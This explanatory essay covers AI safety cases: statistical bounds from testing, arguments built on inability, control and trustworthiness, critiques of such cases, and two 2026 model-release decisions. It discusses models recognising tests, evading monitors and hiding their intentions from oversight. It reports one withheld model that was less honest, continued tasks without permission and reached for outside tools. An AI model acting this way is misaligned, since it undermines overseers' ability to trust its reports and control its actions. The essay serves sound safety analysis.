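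Models can also behave differently because they recognise a test. If a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 300 of 3,000 clean tests are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. The rule of three then gives a bound of 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, the clean results provide no bound.

### What a safety case has to establish

Since no single method provides the bound, some developers and researchers want companies to combine their evidence in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulators introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. To write a safety case, a company has to describe the system, where people will use it, what harm it could do and how much risk is acceptable. It then has to connect each safety claim to evidence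 through an argument that others can check.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for AI safety cases in 2024, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since built on it. It sorts the main arguments into four types:

- **Inability.** The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried or somebody asked it to.
- **Control.** The model might be able to cause one, but the safeguards around it would prevent it from doing so.
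- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause one despite the safeguards, but it will behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference.** AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

An inability argument requires the least precise forecast, as long as the model is clearly too weak. If the model fails at the early steps of making a weapon even with expert help and the best available tools, the developer doesn't need to know how often it would be willing to try. This argument stops working as models become more capable. A control argument depends on how often the monitors catch a model that may be trying to evade them. A trustworthiness argument is harder still, because it requires a worst-case prediction about the model's own behaviour. If the model can recognise tests, neither the rule of three nor a forecast from a sample of queries provides such a prediction.

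People who defer to advisers would still need evidence that the advisers judge correctly on questions that people can't check themselves. A long record of correct answers to easier questions would be some evidence, but like other clean records, it would be weaker evidence when the questions change.

In 2024, Anthropic sketched possible safety arguments meant to put an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe from models that might be capable of sabotage. One relied on interpretability, another on monitoring and containment, and another on showing that training gave the model no incentive to develop dangerous goals. Anthropic also listed assumptions that researchers would still have to test.

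Marie Buhl and colleagues, who made an early case for using safety cases in AI, found little clarity about what one would look like for the most advanced models. The difficulty is mostly in arguing from test results to a safety requirement. A company can easily report that a model passed 3,000 tests and set a limit of one catastrophe in a billion uses, but researchers don't have an accepted method for using those results to show that the model meets the limit.

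### Objections to AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues work on safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases, and they think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of a project and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, change the design to reduce it, and record why the remaining risk is acceptable. AI researchers have mostly written about arguments that a company would assemble after finishing the model.

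Feakins and colleagues compare safety cases for AI with those for aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the evidence. In AI safety cases, developers tend to argue that a model is safe because they looked for problems and didn't find any. Feakins and colleagues warn that the result could be "paper safety", a document that people write to justify a decision they have already made.

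Feakins and colleagues also find faults in particular proposals. One AI safety case gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks but doesn't explain why that evidence is sufficient. Another proposal gives pretraining its own safety case, although decisions made during pretraining affect every later stage. They also point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries. That success is a reason to expect the same results in AI only if the researchers adopt the methods those industries use.

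This criticism is persuasive about what goes into a safety case. A developer that filtered information about weapons out of the training data has a reason to expect the model to lack that knowledge, whether or not testers ask the right questions. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases during training partly meet what Feakins and colleagues want. But the comparison with aircraft engines is limited, because engineers know how a thicker blade will affect an engine's strength, whereas AI developers often don't know how a change in training will affect rare behaviour, and keeping better records of their decisions would not give them that knowledge.

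Ryan Greenblatt objected on different grounds in 2025. He argued that if extremely capable AI arrives within a few years, companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which show that the risk of catastrophe is very low. Nobody yet knows how to make such a case, and a company that waited to learn how could fall far behind its competitors. According to Feakins and colleagues, he also worries that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. People whose job is to argue that a model is safe may become less interested in finding problems with it.

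Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt's worry supports their view, because a safety case as they define it collects evidence about risk from the beginning. A well-run process would reduce the bias he describes, particularly if people outside the project could challenge the argument, but it would do less about competition. Companies that can't produce a high-assurance case still have to decide whether to release their models, and two decisions in September 2026 show what they use instead.

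### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

The internal tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to replace. Saachi Jain said the newer model did worse on both honesty and staying within its authorised scope. It continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

To decide against release, OpenAI only needed to know whether the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. If the tests were roughly representative, it was. OpenAI didn't need to know how often the new model would deceive people in ordinary use, or whether a deception would ever lead to a catastrophe. It also had relatively little to lose by withholding the model, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI could use the same base model for further RL. A fairly small amount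 of unfavorable evidence was therefore enough.

The decision would also have been the same if the tests had understated the model's bad behaviour. A model that recognises tests usually has reason to behave better in them, so poor results are hard to dismiss. The test tasks may have been unusually tempting, and customers might rarely have seen the same behaviour. In that case, OpenAI lost some revenue and its customers waited longer for an improved model.

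Approving a successor from the same base model will be harder. Suppose a model with a serious fault has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests by luck. If a company trains and tests up to five such models and releases the first to pass, it has a 41% chance of releasing a faulty model. The company can reduce this risk by holding back some tests until it has chosen a candidate, and by finding out why the earlier model failed.

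### Releasing Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before news of OpenAI's decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of the model, gives different arguments for different dangers. Anthropic argued that Opus 5.5 could not help create new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had led the company to the same conclusion about an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. For known weapons, Anthropic assumed that Opus 5.5 could help and added safeguards to block such requests.

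Anthropic also relied on safeguards against other kinds of misuse. When it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections used in its products, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic temporarily gave its cyber safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, while it worked to reduce false alarms. The cost-loss rule supports starting with the wider margin, because a missed attack could do much more damage than a false alarm, which inconveniences a customer.

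Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as "low". Some of the evidence was comparative, as it had been for GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit and was much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its testing, which it acknowledged still had limits.

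*Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios. Even if the model had been run once in each and never failed, by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 15,000 failures in 10 million similar situations. Designers of such audits usually choose situations that tempt a model to misbehave, so the model would probably fail less often in ordinary use. But that is a judgement, and the number of scenarios doesn't help to confirm it.

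The audit is good evidence that Opus 5.5 behaves better than its predecessors. To conclude that the risk of catastrophe was low, Anthropic also needed an argument about failures the audit would have missed. For this it referred to its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which is close to a safety case in form. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around its oversight unnoticed. It also argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

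Some of these claims serve as backups for others. For example, if a model has dangerous tendencies in certain situations, monitoring may still catch it. But most of the claims depend on the one about covert capabilities, so they could all fail for the same reason. If a model could hide its intentions from Anthropic's tests and monitors, the clean test results and the lack of serious incidents would be much weaker evidence, and monitoring would be less likely to limit the harm.

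Another part of the argument is that Anthropic has not found severe, pervasive misalignment in its earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini offer a way to judge how much such a record is worth. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and an observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Ten successes would give a probability of 11/12, leaving an 8% chance that the next model is different. Anthropic has other evidence, including experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, so its estimate of that risk can reasonably be lower. The formula assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

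The *Risk Report* deals mainly with two earlier models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, so applying its conclusion to Opus 5.5 is an extrapolation. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limits of its argument, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If either were true, the earlier models would be a poor guide to Opus 5.5.

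When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the beginning of September, it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It explained that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The change shows that Anthropic revises the rating in response to evidence. But neither rating gives a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold, or at what level Anthropic would have refused to release the models.

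Outside testing did little to settle this question. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten working days and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

A model that behaves better than its predecessor can still produce more failures overall if people use it more. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, which gives customers a reason to increase their use. If a new model fails half as often per task but people use it for three times as many tasks, the number of failures rises by 50%.
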